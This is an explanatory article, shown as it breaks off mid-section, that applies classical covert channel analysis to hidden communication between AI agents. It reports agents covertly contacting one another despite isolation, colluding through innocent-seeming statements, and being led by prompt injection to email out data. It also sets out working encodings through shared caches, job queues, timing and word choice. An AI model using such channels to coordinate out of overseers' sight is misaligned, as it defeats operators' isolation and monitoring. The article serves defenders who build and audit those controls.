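# Covert Channel Analysis and Hidden Communication Between AI Agents

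## Covert channels, steganography and collusion defined

A covert channel is a path by which two parties pass information in breach of a system's security policy, using something not meant for that communication. For example, an operating system may forbid two programs to exchange files or messages but let both store data on the same disk. The first program can either fill the disk or leave room on it, and the second can try to save a file and see whether it gets an error. Each attempt can pass one bit of forbidden information. From the 1970s to the 1990s, largely in work for the US Department of Defense, researchers developed covert channel analysis, a set of methods for finding such channels, measuring how fast they carry information and slowing them down. This work matters again because companies now run AI agents in groups, and the agents might send each other hidden messages or work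 together toward something their operators would forbid. Whether the old methods would detect this depends on what they assume about the two parties.

### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described the problem from which the field grew. A customer runs someone else's program, which Lampson called the service, on confidential data. For example, a company might run an outside firm's payroll program on its salary list. Operating systems could already stop the service from reading anything the customer had not given it, but they could not stop it from passing the salary list to the program's owner. Such a leak generally leaves no sign, whereas a miscalculation leaves wrong results that the customer can use to demand compensation.

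Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious. The service can remember the data until its owner next calls it, write the data into a file in the owner's directory, or send the owner a message. The bill is a less obvious leak, because the service's owner has to receive a copy and the service can encode data in the amount. A charge of $10.01 instead of $10.02 could answer one yes-or-no question about the salary list, which conveys one bit if both answers are equally likely. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted form of bill would cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, and that eliminating it would take much more effort.

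File locks are a faster channel. Many systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. The service either opens a file for reading or leaves it closed. The owner's program then tries to open the same file for writing, and whether it gets an error conveys one bit. Lampson gave a working procedure that uses three files to send a stream of any length. One file carries the data, the service uses another to signal that a bit is ready, and the owner's program uses the third to acknowledge it.

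The service can also vary how heavily it uses the processor and the disk, while a program running alongside it detects the machine speeding up and slowing down. Other users' work disturbs this signal, but codes from information theory can still get a message through, perhaps very slowly, as long as the service has any effect on the machine.

Lampson sorted leaks into three kinds. Storage channels use anything the operating system keeps, such as file locks, that one program can write and another can read. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill. He used "covert" only for channels "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the load on the machine.

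Cutting the service off from every other program would stop the leaks, but hardly any useful service could run that way, because even a harmless-looking request to the operating system calls another program. Lampson proposed instead that the customer decide what goes into the bill and the system load. Purchase orders already handle bills this way. The vendor publishes its prices, the customer computes the charge, and the vendor may refuse the job. For the load, the operating system would have to hold the service to a pattern the customer had specified, by slowing it down or adding pointless disk accesses, which could be inefficient. For a customer who can accept some leakage, Lampson's more efficient alternative was to limit the channel's capacity, which is the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably under any encoding.

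Much of the later work in the field tries to follow that advice, and it has the same weakness that Lampson admitted. Defenders must find all the channels before they can close or limit them, and he doubted that there would be a rigorous way to find them all in any system of even moderate complexity.

### What the 1985 criteria changed

The US Department of Defense used the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria (TCSEC) to judge which computers it could trust with classified material. The criteria were first published in 1983 and became a departmental standard in December 1985. "Trusted" here describes systems built to pass such an evaluation, and is unrelated to the security chips later sold as "trusted computing". The policy behind the higher grades was mandatory, so users could not waive it. Every user, program and file had a security level, and information could flow from a lower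 level to a higher one but not from a higher level to a lower one.

The TCSEC chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* defines a covert channel as any channel that a process (a running program) can exploit to transfer information in violation of the security policy. There are two types: storage channels, in which one process changes stored state and another reads it, directly or indirectly, and timing channels, in which one process affects how long something takes and another measures the delay. Lampson had treated storage channels as separate from covert ones, but this definition includes them, and it classes the load on the machine as a timing channel. It leaves out his "legitimate" channels, which people in the field had come to call information hiding, as Millen noted in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*.

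Millen also described how he first encountered a storage channel. He had just proved that an experimental operating system kernel obeyed the Bell-LaPadula model, the standard formal statement of the rules on security levels. Then the kernel's designer explained that a high-level process could signal to a low-level one by using up the disk quota. The proof was correct, but the model covers who may read and write which data, not a quota that two processes share.

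The larger change was to define covert channels by what a security policy forbids rather than by what a channel was designed for. Virgil Gligor wrote the official guide for the National Computer Security Center, which evaluated systems against the TCSEC. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) gives five definitions. Four of them, including Lampson's, depend on the mechanism. A channel is covert if it was not designed to carry information, or if it uses things that nobody normally treats as data. The fifth, from work by Tsai and others in 1990, depends on the policy. Given a security model and an operating system that implements it, a possible communication between two processes is covert if and only if the model forbids communication between the two parties those processes represent.

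The same path can therefore be covert on one system and authorised on another. If the policy forbids two processes from ever communicating, a signal through the disk quota is covert in both directions. If the policy lets information flow upward, the signal from the low process to the high one is allowed. Gligor also concluded that where users may share their own files freely, there is no point asking whether a malicious program could leak the contents covertly, because it can simply give the files away. Similarly, a company that has never specified what information each of its AI agents may share with which others has no covert channels in the TCSEC's sense, even if those agents communicate secretly.

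The distinction between storage and timing channels matters less. Gligor saw no fundamental theoretical difference between them, because replacing a clock with a shared variable turns a timing channel into a storage channel. He kept the two terms only for consistency with the TCSEC.

What a developer had to do depended on the grade it wanted. Below class B2 the TCSEC asked for no covert channel analysis. The higher classes built on one another:

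| Class | Search for | Also required |
|---|---|---|
| B2 | Storage channels | The maximum bandwidth of each, by measurement or engineering estimate; the ability to record events that could serve to exploit one; tests of the methods used to reduce bandwidth |
| B3 | Storage and timing channels | As for B2 |
| A1 | Storage and timing channels | As for B3, with formal methods in the analysis |

Bandwidth in this literature means a channel's rate in bits per second; under the guideline, anything above 100 was high. Formal methods meant mathematically analyzing a precise specification of the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security policy to hold. Gligor added that a search method should be repeatable, so that independent evaluators using the same documents get the same results.

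### Telling the channels apart

Covert channels are easy to confuse with three other things, and a defence against one may do nothing about another.

| Term | Is someone sending on purpose? | May the parties talk? | Where the information sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert channel | Yes | Not by this path | In something not meant for it, such as a disk quota |
| Side channel | No | Makes no difference | In a by-product, such as running time |
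| Steganography | Yes | Yes, on permitted subjects | Hidden inside a permitted message |
| Open but unwelcome communication | Yes | Yes | In plain view |

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in July 2026, mainly by creating directories in the cache of a shared software repository. This was a covert channel, specifically a storage channel, because the agents were not supposed to be in contact and the cache was not meant to carry messages. It was covert in this sense even though anyone who looked in the cache could read the messages.

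Side channels are hard to tell apart from covert channels because the difference is intent. A payroll program takes longer on a longer staff list, so anyone who can time it learns roughly how many people the company employs, though nobody is sending anything. If someone adds a few lines that make the program pause whenever a certain name is on the list, the same measurement picks up a deliberate signal. Timing alone may not distinguish the two, so an evaluator would have to read the program. Intent also affects how bad the leak can get, because a deliberate sender can pick the most valuable facts and a code that uses the channel's full capacity, while an accidental leak contains only what the program happens to reveal.

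Lampson's bill is hard to classify. Lampson treated it as a legitimate channel that the service misused, but under the TCSEC's wording it is a covert channel, because the leak violates the policy. It is most useful to class it as steganography, with the amount as the cover, the innocent message that contains the hidden one. An administrator can close off a disk quota signal without blocking any legitimate communication, but blocking the bill would also prevent payment. The monitor, the party watching for hidden messages, therefore has to let the cover through and look for hidden messages inside it.

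Open communication can be just as hard to classify. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports work by Guo and others in which agents colluded through statements that were all true and individually harmless, but whose sequence carried coordination signals. The survey counts this as collusion without steganography, which steganography detectors cannot catch. That classification seems right only in some cases. If one supplier's agent truthfully tells a rival's agent that its factory is full until spring, and the rival raises its bid, the message has no hidden meaning. If the agents have agreed that mentioning the factory before the weather means "bid high", the order of the remarks carries a hidden message, which is steganography.

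Collusion is coordination among agents, whichever channel they use, toward an end that the people responsible for them have forbidden or would forbid. The leading example in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) is a procurement auction that suppliers' agents rig, though each agent seems entirely honest when examined alone. Collusion may not require any messages. Two bidding agents with similar training could both settle on high prices without communicating, and a search for channels between them would find nothing.

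### The prisoners' problem

In 1983, Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories described what became the standard scenario for steganography. Two accomplices are held in widely separated cells and can communicate only through messages that the warden's agents carry. The warden allows this because he hopes to trick one of them with a forged or altered message, but he insists on reading every message. The prisoners agree because they need to plan an escape, but only on the condition that they can check that each message really comes from the other. They must therefore hide the plan in messages that the warden will read and find innocent.

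*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) traced the story to real schemes for verifying a nuclear test ban treaty. The host of the communication line wants to be sure that the messages contain only the agreed data, and the receiver wants to be sure that the host has not forged them. So the sender encrypts each message with a secret key, and the host gets a different key that can decrypt messages but not create them.

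Simmons showed how to smuggle one bit past such a host. The sender secretly has two encryption keys where the host believes there is one. The two keys turn the same message into different ciphers, both of which the host's key decrypts correctly. The sender uses one key to send a 0 and the other to send a 1. The host decrypts the cipher, finds the message it expected and lets it pass. The receiver, who knows both secret keys, also decrypts the message, then encrypts it again with each key to see which result matches the cipher that arrived.

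The host is right that the message contains nothing hidden, because the sender conveys the bit by choosing between two valid ways of sending the message. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. He found that two digital signature schemes could carry a hidden message as long as the open one, though another cryptographer broke one of those schemes within a week of the conference. Writers of ordinary prose and language models make this kind of choice in almost every sentence, since most things can be said in several ways.

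### Tokens, agents and scaffolds

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again to choose the next one. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

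How much could the choice among those four words convey? The measure is entropy, the average number of bits needed to record the outcome of a random choice. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to predict, and a coin with two heads has none. The four words have an entropy of about 1.75 bits. After "The square root of 4 is", the entropy would be close to zero, because a competent model will nearly always continue with "2". A sender who chooses words to encode a secret message, instead of sampling them at random, can therefore hide more in varied text than in text where every word is predictable. The survey of threats to agents puts the entropy of typical messages between agents at several bits per token.

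An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can send messages and take actions as well as produce text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that receive a goal, often in ordinary language, and pursue it with tools such as memory, a web browser and a computer interface. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model that passes its messages, runs its tools and stores its files. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists delegating tasks to other agents among the actions an agent may take with little or no human oversight.

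Delegation is a large part of the reason to monitor messages between agents. When one agent hands work to another, their messages may be the only record of what they agreed to do. People can read these messages, which also pass through the scaffold, a convenient place for a monitor. But the monitor has access only to the agents' messages, tool calls and timing, and often not to all of those. It cannot directly observe why an agent chose one wording over another.

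*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) replaces the service and its owner in Lampson's story with AI agents. Both are learned endpoints, a sender and a receiver whose behaviour comes from training rather than a written specification. They also have what Schroeder de Witt calls shared coordination resources, such as common knowledge about the world, which can help them settle on what to signal without discussing it.

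### The classical threat model

Evaluators in the 1980s assumed that both ends of a covert channel were hostile and had agreed on a code in advance. The sender is a Trojan horse, a useful program with hidden functions, run by an unsuspecting user who has access to secrets. The receiver is a program at a lower security level, written to listen for the sender. In one of Gligor's examples, two programs on separate processors of one machine have agreed beforehand that the sender will signal a 1 by running at a certain moment and a 0 by staying idle. Simmons's prisoners also need to prepare, since the receiver must already have the secret keys. In Lampson's example, reaching agreement takes no effort because the service and the person reading the bill are on the same side from the start.

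Millen wrote that such an attack requires someone to plant the Trojan horse, which must then find the sensitive data, encode it and leak it over a long time while the receiver runs alongside. Neither program may set off an alarm in the audit records. For years nobody would say openly whether anyone had tried this outside a demonstration, but according to Millen, Bob Morris answered "Yes" when the question came up at a workshop.

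Assuming the worst about the sender and receiver simplified the analysis. An upper limit on what the best possible code could carry also covers every worse code, so an evaluator does not need to consider the two programs' goals or how well they cooperate. But Gligor excluded channels that only administrators could exploit, reasoning that people with that much access can usually disclose secrets in easier ways.

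## Finding every shared resource that could carry a signal

To guide the search for covert channels, Gligor treated each one as a combination of a variable inside the trusted computing base, the operations a sender can use to alter it, and the operations a receiver can use to view the result. A complete search would find every such combination, including those that use processor instructions.

How close evaluators came to finding every shared resource depended on what they worked from. Every product had manuals, but manuals leave out how a system works inside and are usually written after it is too late to change the design. Formal specifications revealed problems earlier, though they often omitted code that developers considered irrelevant to security, such as performance monitoring and debugging code, whose variables could still carry a signal. Source code potentially contained every storage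 channel except those in the hardware, but analyzing it took the most labour. Someone examining the scaffold around AI agents has a similar choice between tool descriptions, design documents and code.

### The shared resource matrix

Richard Kemmerer published the shared resource matrix, one of the most widely used search methods, in 1983. Millen recalled that people preferred it to the alternatives because they could apply it with only a summary of a system's commands, though he did not recommend doing so.

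The matrix has a row for each attribute of a shared resource, such as the free space on a disk, and a column for each operation that programs can ask the system to carry out. (Gligor's guide swaps the rows and columns.) The analyst writes R where an operation reads the attribute and M where it modifies it. Reading is meant broadly, so an operation that returns an error when the disk is full counts as reading the free space, even if it never reports a number.

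Suppose a company runs two AI agents. The contracts agent works on confidential customer contracts, the website agent writes public pages, and company policy forbids any information to pass from the contracts agent to the website agent. The agents cannot message each other or open each other's files, but they share four things:

- **A file store.** Saving a file fails if the store is full.
- **A package cache.** When an agent fetches a software package, the cache returns it with a note of whether it already had a copy. If it did not, it downloads the package and keeps it.
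- **A job queue.** An agent that submits a job learns the job's place in the queue.
- **A log.** Agents can add notes to the log but cannot read it. When the log reaches a certain length, the scaffold moves it to the file store and starts a new one.

The matrix for this system is small:

| Attribute | Save a file | Fetch a package | Submit a job | Add a log note | Archive the log (scaffold only) |
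|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free space in the file store | R, M | | | | R, M |
| Which packages the cache holds | | R, M | | | |
| Number of jobs waiting | | | R, M | | |
| Length of the log | (R) | | | M | R, M |

The entry in brackets comes from the next step, where the analyst looks for indirect reading. If an operation reads one attribute, and something else changes that attribute depending on the value of a second, the operation indirectly reads the second attribute too. For example, saving a file reads the free space, and archiving the log uses up free space, which the scaffold does only when the log is long enough. An agent that saves a file may therefore learn something about the length of the log. The analyst adds an R for each indirect reading and repeats the search until there are no more to add, which is called taking the transitive closure. Here this adds only one entry, but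 it would be easy to miss. The website agent has no permission to read the log, so someone who checked only permissions would have considered the log safe.

The analyst then looks for rows that could form a channel. Kemmerer set four conditions for a storage channel:

1. The sender and receiver both have access to the same attribute.
2. The sender can make it change.
3. The receiver can detect the change.
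4. The two have some way to start and to keep in step.

For a timing channel, the receiver also needs a clock or something that can serve as one, and the sender must be able to affect how long the receiver waits.

In the example, all four rows meet the first three conditions for a storage channel. The analyst marks a row L if the policy already gives the two parties a legal channel, N if the receiver would learn nothing useful, S if the sender and receiver are the same program, and P if the row is a potential channel. All four rows get a P for signals from the contracts agent to the website agent. If the policy lets public information flow the other way, signals in that direction get an L.

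The last step is to write out how someone could use each potential channel. The free space can carry the same signal as a disk quota. To use the cache, the agents must share a list of obscure packages. The contracts agent fetches the first package to send a 1 and skips it to send a 0, and the website agent fetches the same package to see whether the cache already had it. This fetch caches the package, so each package conveys only one bit, but public repositories hold a great many. The queue can carry more per attempt. If the contracts agent submits zero to seven jobs, the website agent's place in the queue conveys three bits, as long as no jobs finish and nobody else submits any. The log would be the slowest, because the contracts agent has to write enough notes to trigger archiving, and the website agent can notice the effect only when the file store is nearly full.

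A defender can use these scenarios as a list of what to fix. The company could give each agent its own storage quota and cache, stop reporting queue positions, and keep old logs somewhere else. Gligor considered such partitioning effective for some channels but not always possible, because it can reduce performance.

Some potential channels are unusable. In Gligor's analysis of Secure Xenix, a version of Unix, the operation that starts a new process alters the system's table of open files, so it gets an entry in the matrix. But the operation only raises a counter, so a sender can't use it to signal through the table. Giving the counter its own row removes the problem. Similarly, if the company gives each agent a separate storage quota but the analyst keeps a single row for free space, the matrix will show a channel that no longer works.

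Missed channels are a greater concern. Gligor compared a matrix for three Xenix variables, which an analyst had built from the manuals, with an automated analysis of the source code. The analyst had missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. More than half of the entries for the operations the analyst did find were incomplete. For timing channels, Gligor judged the method no more effective than an ad hoc look at each system call. This matters for the package cache because, even if the company deletes the note about whether a package was already there, the website agent may still be able to tell from how quickly the package arrives.

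### Covert flow trees

Kemmerer and Phillip Porras later developed covert flow trees, which start from a suspected channel and work backwards. The top of a tree is a goal, such as signalling through the length of the log. The goal has two branches, and both must succeed: the sender changes the attribute, and the receiver detects the change. The receiver can detect it directly or through another attribute, which gets its own branch. The operations at the bottom of the tree form a complete attack in this example: add notes until the scaffold archives the log, then try to save a file. An analyst using the matrix would have to work out that sequence.

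The analyst has to draw a tree for every attribute and cut a tree off where attributes affect each other in a loop. A tree contains only the operations the analyst knew about, so drawing one doesn't reveal operations missing from the manual.

One agent can affect another through external stimuli, meaning events that prompt an agent to act, as well as through shared resources. *A Formulation of the Potential for Communication Condition using C2KA* (2014) covers both and gives an algebraic test of whether two agents could communicate. For example, if the scaffold starts the website agent whenever a job finishes, the contracts agent can signal by choosing when to submit a job. An analyst could add this to the matrix as an attribute, but only after noticing that starting an agent can convey information.

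### Following information through code

Information-flow analysis, which Dorothy Denning and others developed in the 1970s, examines each statement in a specification or program. The statement "a := b" copies b into a, so information flows from b to a. The statement "if balance > 1000 then w := 1 else w := 0" never copies the balance, but anyone who sees w learns whether the balance is above 1,000. Information therefore also flows from the balance to w, which programmers call an implicit flow.

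An analysis tool turns each flow into a formula about security levels. For "a := b", the level of a must be at least as high as the level of b. The tool tries to prove the formulas, usually with an automatic theorem prover. Any formula it cannot prove may indicate a covert channel.

Most of these warnings were false. Gligor reported that an analysis of Honeywell's SCOMP system left 68 formulas unproved, of which only 14 corresponded to covert channels. Another tool flagged 117 illegal flows in a program of about twenty lines, and all but one were false. Millen's colleagues called such mistakes "formal flows".

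The main cause was that the tools needed a fixed security level for every variable, but the variables that make up covert channels often have no fixed level. The level of a variable inside the operating system may depend on which program is using it. In Secure Xenix, for example, a tool would flag a flow through a message queue even though the code checks the caller's security level before allowing the flow. An analysis that took such checks into account avoided these false alarms, but applying it by hand to Secure Xenix took two programmer-years. Gligor and a colleague later automated much of the work, though a person still had to decide which of the remaining channels were usable.

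Most of the tools also analyzed formal specifications rather than code. Millen noted that programmers disliked writing specifications, so the tools saw little use. A clean result showed only that the specification had no illegal flows, so the finished program could still have some.

### Noninterference

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a more general test: one program sends no information to another if deleting everything it did would make no difference to what the other sees. Gligor's guide states this precisely. Treat the trusted computing base as a machine that receives requests and returns outputs. Let w be a sequence of requests ending with one from program Y. Let Y(w) be the output that Y gets for that last request, and let w/X be the same sequence without any of program X's requests. Then X does not interfere with Y if, for every such sequence w,

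Y(w) = Y(w/X)

For example, suppose the contracts agent fetches an obscure package and the website agent then fetches the same one. The cache's response shows that it already had a copy. Without the first request, the response would have shown a new download. The outputs differ, so the contracts agent interferes with the website agent. The definition also covers delayed effects, because w can be any length.

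Nobody can check every possible history, so Goguen and Meseguer proved the unwinding theorem, which reduces the problem to single steps. Two states of the machine are equivalent for Y if no series of later requests would let Y tell them apart. X does not interfere with Y if and only if each of X's requests leaves the machine in a state that is equivalent for Y to the one before.

To use the theorem, an analyst gives each variable in the machine a security level and assumes that Y cannot see variables above its level. The analyst then has to prove that what Y gets back depends only on variables Y may see, that requests from higher-level programs never change those variables, and that hidden variables never affect visible ones later. The package cache fails these conditions whichever level the analyst gives the list of cached packages. If the list is confidential, the website agent's output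 depends on something it may not see, and if the list is public, the contracts agent changes something the website agent can see.

Millen thought noninterference came closer than information-flow analysis to the actual set of covert channels, but found it hard to apply. The analyst had to choose which parts of the machine each program could see, and a poor choice brought back the false alarms. Gligor called the method optimistic because it tries to prove that there is no interference. It therefore suits programs that share very little, not an operating system kernel with many shared variables. It also covers only the outputs in the model, so if the analyst leaves out response times, a successful proof does not rule out timing channels.

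The definition also suggests a test for agents. A defender could record the tool calls that both agents make, delete the contracts agent's calls, replay the rest from the same starting point, and check whether the scaffold still returns the same results to the website agent. The replay runs neither model, so randomness in the models would not affect it. The test could reveal only channels that the recorded calls use, but it would test the actual scaffold rather than a description of it.

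### Listing the scaffold's operations and the model's messages

The matrix requires a full account of the operations between two parties, but not of the parties. Evaluators in the 1980s could therefore use it without examining the attacker's Trojan horse, which they did not have. Schroeder de Witt argues that removing every covert channel is impractical for sufficiently capable learned agents, because such agents generally have no complete behavioural specification. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone can list every way two agents might encode information, but a weaker objection to listing what they share, because the file store, cache and queue are ordinary software that works the same way whatever the model uses it for.

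The matrix does not help with hidden signals in the messages that agents write. Suppose the company lets the contracts agent tell the website agent about deadlines. The matrix gains a row for the text of the message, with an M under "send" and an R under "receive", and the analyst correctly marks it L because the policy allows it. But the contracts agent could still encode a customer's name in its choice of words, the order of its points or its punctuation. The analyst could add rows for all of these without knowing whether the list was complete, because what a message can mean is open-ended and depends partly on what the receiver has learned to notice. Sending a message is a single operation however much it hides, so counting a scaffold's operations does not measure how much information its text can hide.

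*AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for AI agents, prohibits agents from exchanging raw data, but they can still signal through the timing of their calls, the length of their outputs, whether they call an interface at all, and which of several legitimate summaries or phrasings they choose. A defender can restrict the first three from outside the model. Restricting the fourth means limiting what the agent may write, for example by making it fill in a fixed template.

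Even the scaffold's operations may be hard to list in full. If an agent can run commands on a computer, "run a command" is also a single operation with many possible effects. But an analyst can list the requests that commands make to the operating system or the network, as evaluators did for Xenix. Agents with web access can also leave messages on outside sites that the company does not control. And if the scaffold uses a model to summarize old conversations, that operation is itself a learned system, so an analyst would have to assume that the summary could reveal anything in the original conversation.

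In practice, people overlook much simpler shared resources. The OpenAI agents that made contact in July 2026 used a package repository that, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, nobody had specifically designed to keep its users apart. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) audited several setups for testing agents and found similar opportunities to communicate. In one coding benchmark, different attempts at a task shared a workspace, where one attempt could overwrite another's files. In some web-browsing tests, agents had separate browser sessions but shared websites and accounts, and therefore the underlying databases. The audit did not measure how often agents used these opportunities.

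*Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports that in early runs without a sandbox, some agents came across other experiments running in parallel and began interacting with them. The researchers then gave each agent its own view of the file system and blocked network access to everything except the experiment.

A shared resource can carry information between agents even if none of them intends to communicate. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), four agents had access to a scratch store but were not told that it was shared. They found and used one another's results within 20 steps. But they wrote to the store equally often whether or not other agents could see it, which suggests that they were keeping notes for themselves. The classical threat model assumes a deliberate sender, and this case may not have had one. A shared resource matrix would still have identified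 the store, because it records what an operation can do, not why anyone uses it. The paper recommends treating every shared cache, scratch directory or memory service as a communication channel by default. Operators should separate these resources where agents don't need to share them, divide them into namespaces where they do, and record which agent wrote what.

### Information-flow control for agents

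Researchers have also revived information-flow analysis for AI agents, in a form that tracks data while the system runs. They mainly aim to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels every piece of data with whether its source is trusted and who may read it. If one document is open to Ann, Bob and Carol, and another to Bob, Carol and Dan, only Bob and Carol may read something based on both. Nobody can be sure which parts of a prompt influenced a model's answer, so the answer gets the combined label of everything in the prompt. Before the agent calls a tool, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy. For instance, a policy can allow an email to be sent only if every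 recipient may read everything that went into it.

With these rules alone, one confidential document could restrict everything the agent did afterwards. FIDES therefore keeps restricted data in variables, which the agent's main model can pass to tools without receiving the contents. To get information about a variable, the main model can query a second model that has no tools and whose output must follow a fixed format, such as yes or no. The label records the format, and a policy may allow a yes-or-no answer because it conveys at most one bit. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks. Using OpenAI's o1 model, it completed 16% more tasks than a basic agent under policy enforcement.

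Costa and colleagues guarantee explicit secrecy, meaning that confidential data cannot flow directly into public outputs. This guarantee does not cover implicit flows, so an observer who sees which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something from its decisions. Their model also leaves out timing and the length of network packets. Noninterference would cover implicit flows, but they considered it too restrictive, because once an agent had used a tool that may read secrets, it could hardly use any tool with publicly visible effects.

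According to the paper, the remaining leak should be limited. That is reasonable for an accidental leak, but a deliberate sender can make the same kind of choice many times. Choosing between two harmless tools conveys one bit, and so does each yes-or-no answer that the policy lets through. The paper does not claim to stop such a sender. Its threat model assumes a trusted model and an outside attacker who tampers with what the agent reads.

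FIDES still depends on the kind of inventory that Kemmerer described. To label a tool's result correctly, it needs a list of the stored variables the tool may read or write, which are the R and M entries in Kemmerer's matrix. If the package cache isn't listed as something that "fetch a package" reads and writes, the labels will miss any signal that passes through it. Listing the cache means that once the contracts agent fetches a package while handling secrets, every later result from the cache may have to be treated as confidential, so giving each agent its own cache would be simpler.

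CaMeL, another system from 2025, separates planning from reading. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes one model that sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program, and a second that reads untrusted content but cannot issue commands. As the program runs, CaMeL tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. Malicious text can therefore change a variable's value and affect which branch of the plan runs, but it cannot add a step.

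Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two leaks in CaMeL's tracking. One uses a branch that the program does not take. Suppose a program starts with two public variables, both true. If a customer's secret balance is high, the program sets the first variable to false, and CaMeL marks that variable secret. If the first variable is still true, the program then sets the second to false. When the balance is high, the second variable therefore stays true, and CaMeL still treats it as public even though it reveals the balance. The other leak comes from the loop that reruns a plan after a failure. A secret can affect whether the security policy blocks a run, so the outcome can reveal one bit. Because CaMeL does not track the loop, an attacker can extract the whole secret through repeated runs.

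Both kinds of mistake are familiar. Computer scientists have known about the branch problem since the 1970s. The loop lies outside the part of the system that the analysis covers, as did the unspecified code in SCOMP.

Garby and colleagues built an alternative with a machine-checked proof of noninterference. Because a model's output is partly random, the theorem compares probabilities. Restricted inputs cannot change how likely an observer is to see each output, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The theorem covers every program in their language, including agents that write and run code. Programmers can still reclassify data, but must do so openly. Relaxing the rules about trust does not relax the rules about secrecy. In a banking test, an agent built this way resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with its policy checks off.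 Turning those checks on halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) avoids the strictness of noninterference by comparing an agent with a reference version that has the same plan and safeguards but never obeys untrusted content. The agent counts as secure if the reference version has all the same leaks. This is a sensible standard for prompt injection, but it would accept any covert channel that both versions have.

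None of these guarantees automatically extends to a group of agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents treated the database's contents as untrusted. But the coordinating agent included the summary, with the planted instruction, in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as a command from its user and emailed the data to the outside address.

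The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction, which may not depend on anything a tool has returned, and data, which the receiving agent's planning model never sees. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. In a separate test of industrial maintenance tasks, however, CaMeL lowered the task success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2.

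Multi-CaMeL was designed to counter prompt injection, but it also partly solves the problem of hidden messages. A planning model that has never seen a contract cannot hide the contract's contents in its choice of words. Two routes for hidden messages remain. Data can still determine which of several prepared instructions an agent sends, so a choice among eight could convey three bits. The models that do read the data can also write free text to one another, and they could use steganography to hide messages in that permitted text.

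Peters-Gill and colleagues doubt that listing channels and reducing their capacity will be enough as agents become more strategic. But their guarantee covers only agents in a hierarchy, where every message passes between a parent and a child. They leave message queues and shared state to future work, so an operator whose agents share a queue or a cache still has to find any covert channels through it with a method like Kemmerer's matrix.

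## Calculating how many bits a channel can carry

A shared resource matrix shows which channels exist but not how much they can carry. A disk quota that could leak one bit an hour is marked with the same P as a cache that could leak a thousand bits a minute. Evaluators had to tell such channels apart because, as Gligor noted, most decisions about handling a channel depended on its rate.

### Counting the possible signals

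Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), measured a channel's capacity by how many different signals it allows in a given time. A teleprinter with 32 symbols of equal length conveys five bits per symbol, because 32 is 2⁵. At ten symbols a second, its capacity is 50 bits per second.

Symbols of unequal length need more care. Let N(t) be the number of distinguishable signals that last exactly t. A sender who picks one of them conveys at most log₂ N(t) bits, and the capacity is the rate this approaches as the signals get longer:

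C = lim log₂ N(t) / t, as t goes to infinity

The definition assumes a noiseless channel, in which the receiver never mistakes one signal for another.

*An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel* (Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang, 1996) describes a covert channel whose two symbols take different amounts of time. A sender and a receiver take turns on one processor, and the receiver submits a job and times it. The job takes one unit of time if the sender stays idle, which means 0, and two units if the sender also submits a job, which means 1.

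Any signal of length t ends either in a 0, after some signal of length t − 1, or in a 1, after some signal of length t − 2. So

N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2)

There is one signal of length 1, two of length 2 (00 and 1), three of length 3 and five of length 4. There are 89 of length 10, which gives log₂ 89 / 10, or 0.65 bits per unit. For large t the count grows like xᵗ for some number x. Putting xᵗ into the equation gives 1/x + 1/x² = 1, whose positive solution is (1 + √5)/2, about 1.618. The capacity is log₂ 1.618, or about 0.69 bits per unit. If a unit is 10 milliseconds, that is 69 bits per second.

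A sender who used 0 and 1 equally often would convey one bit every 1.5 units, or 0.67 bits per unit. The best code uses 0 about 62% of the time. Symbols then convey slightly less than one bit each, on average, but take less time to send. An evaluator can calculate the limit without finding this code, because N(t) counts every signal that any code could use.

### Millen's method for channels with states

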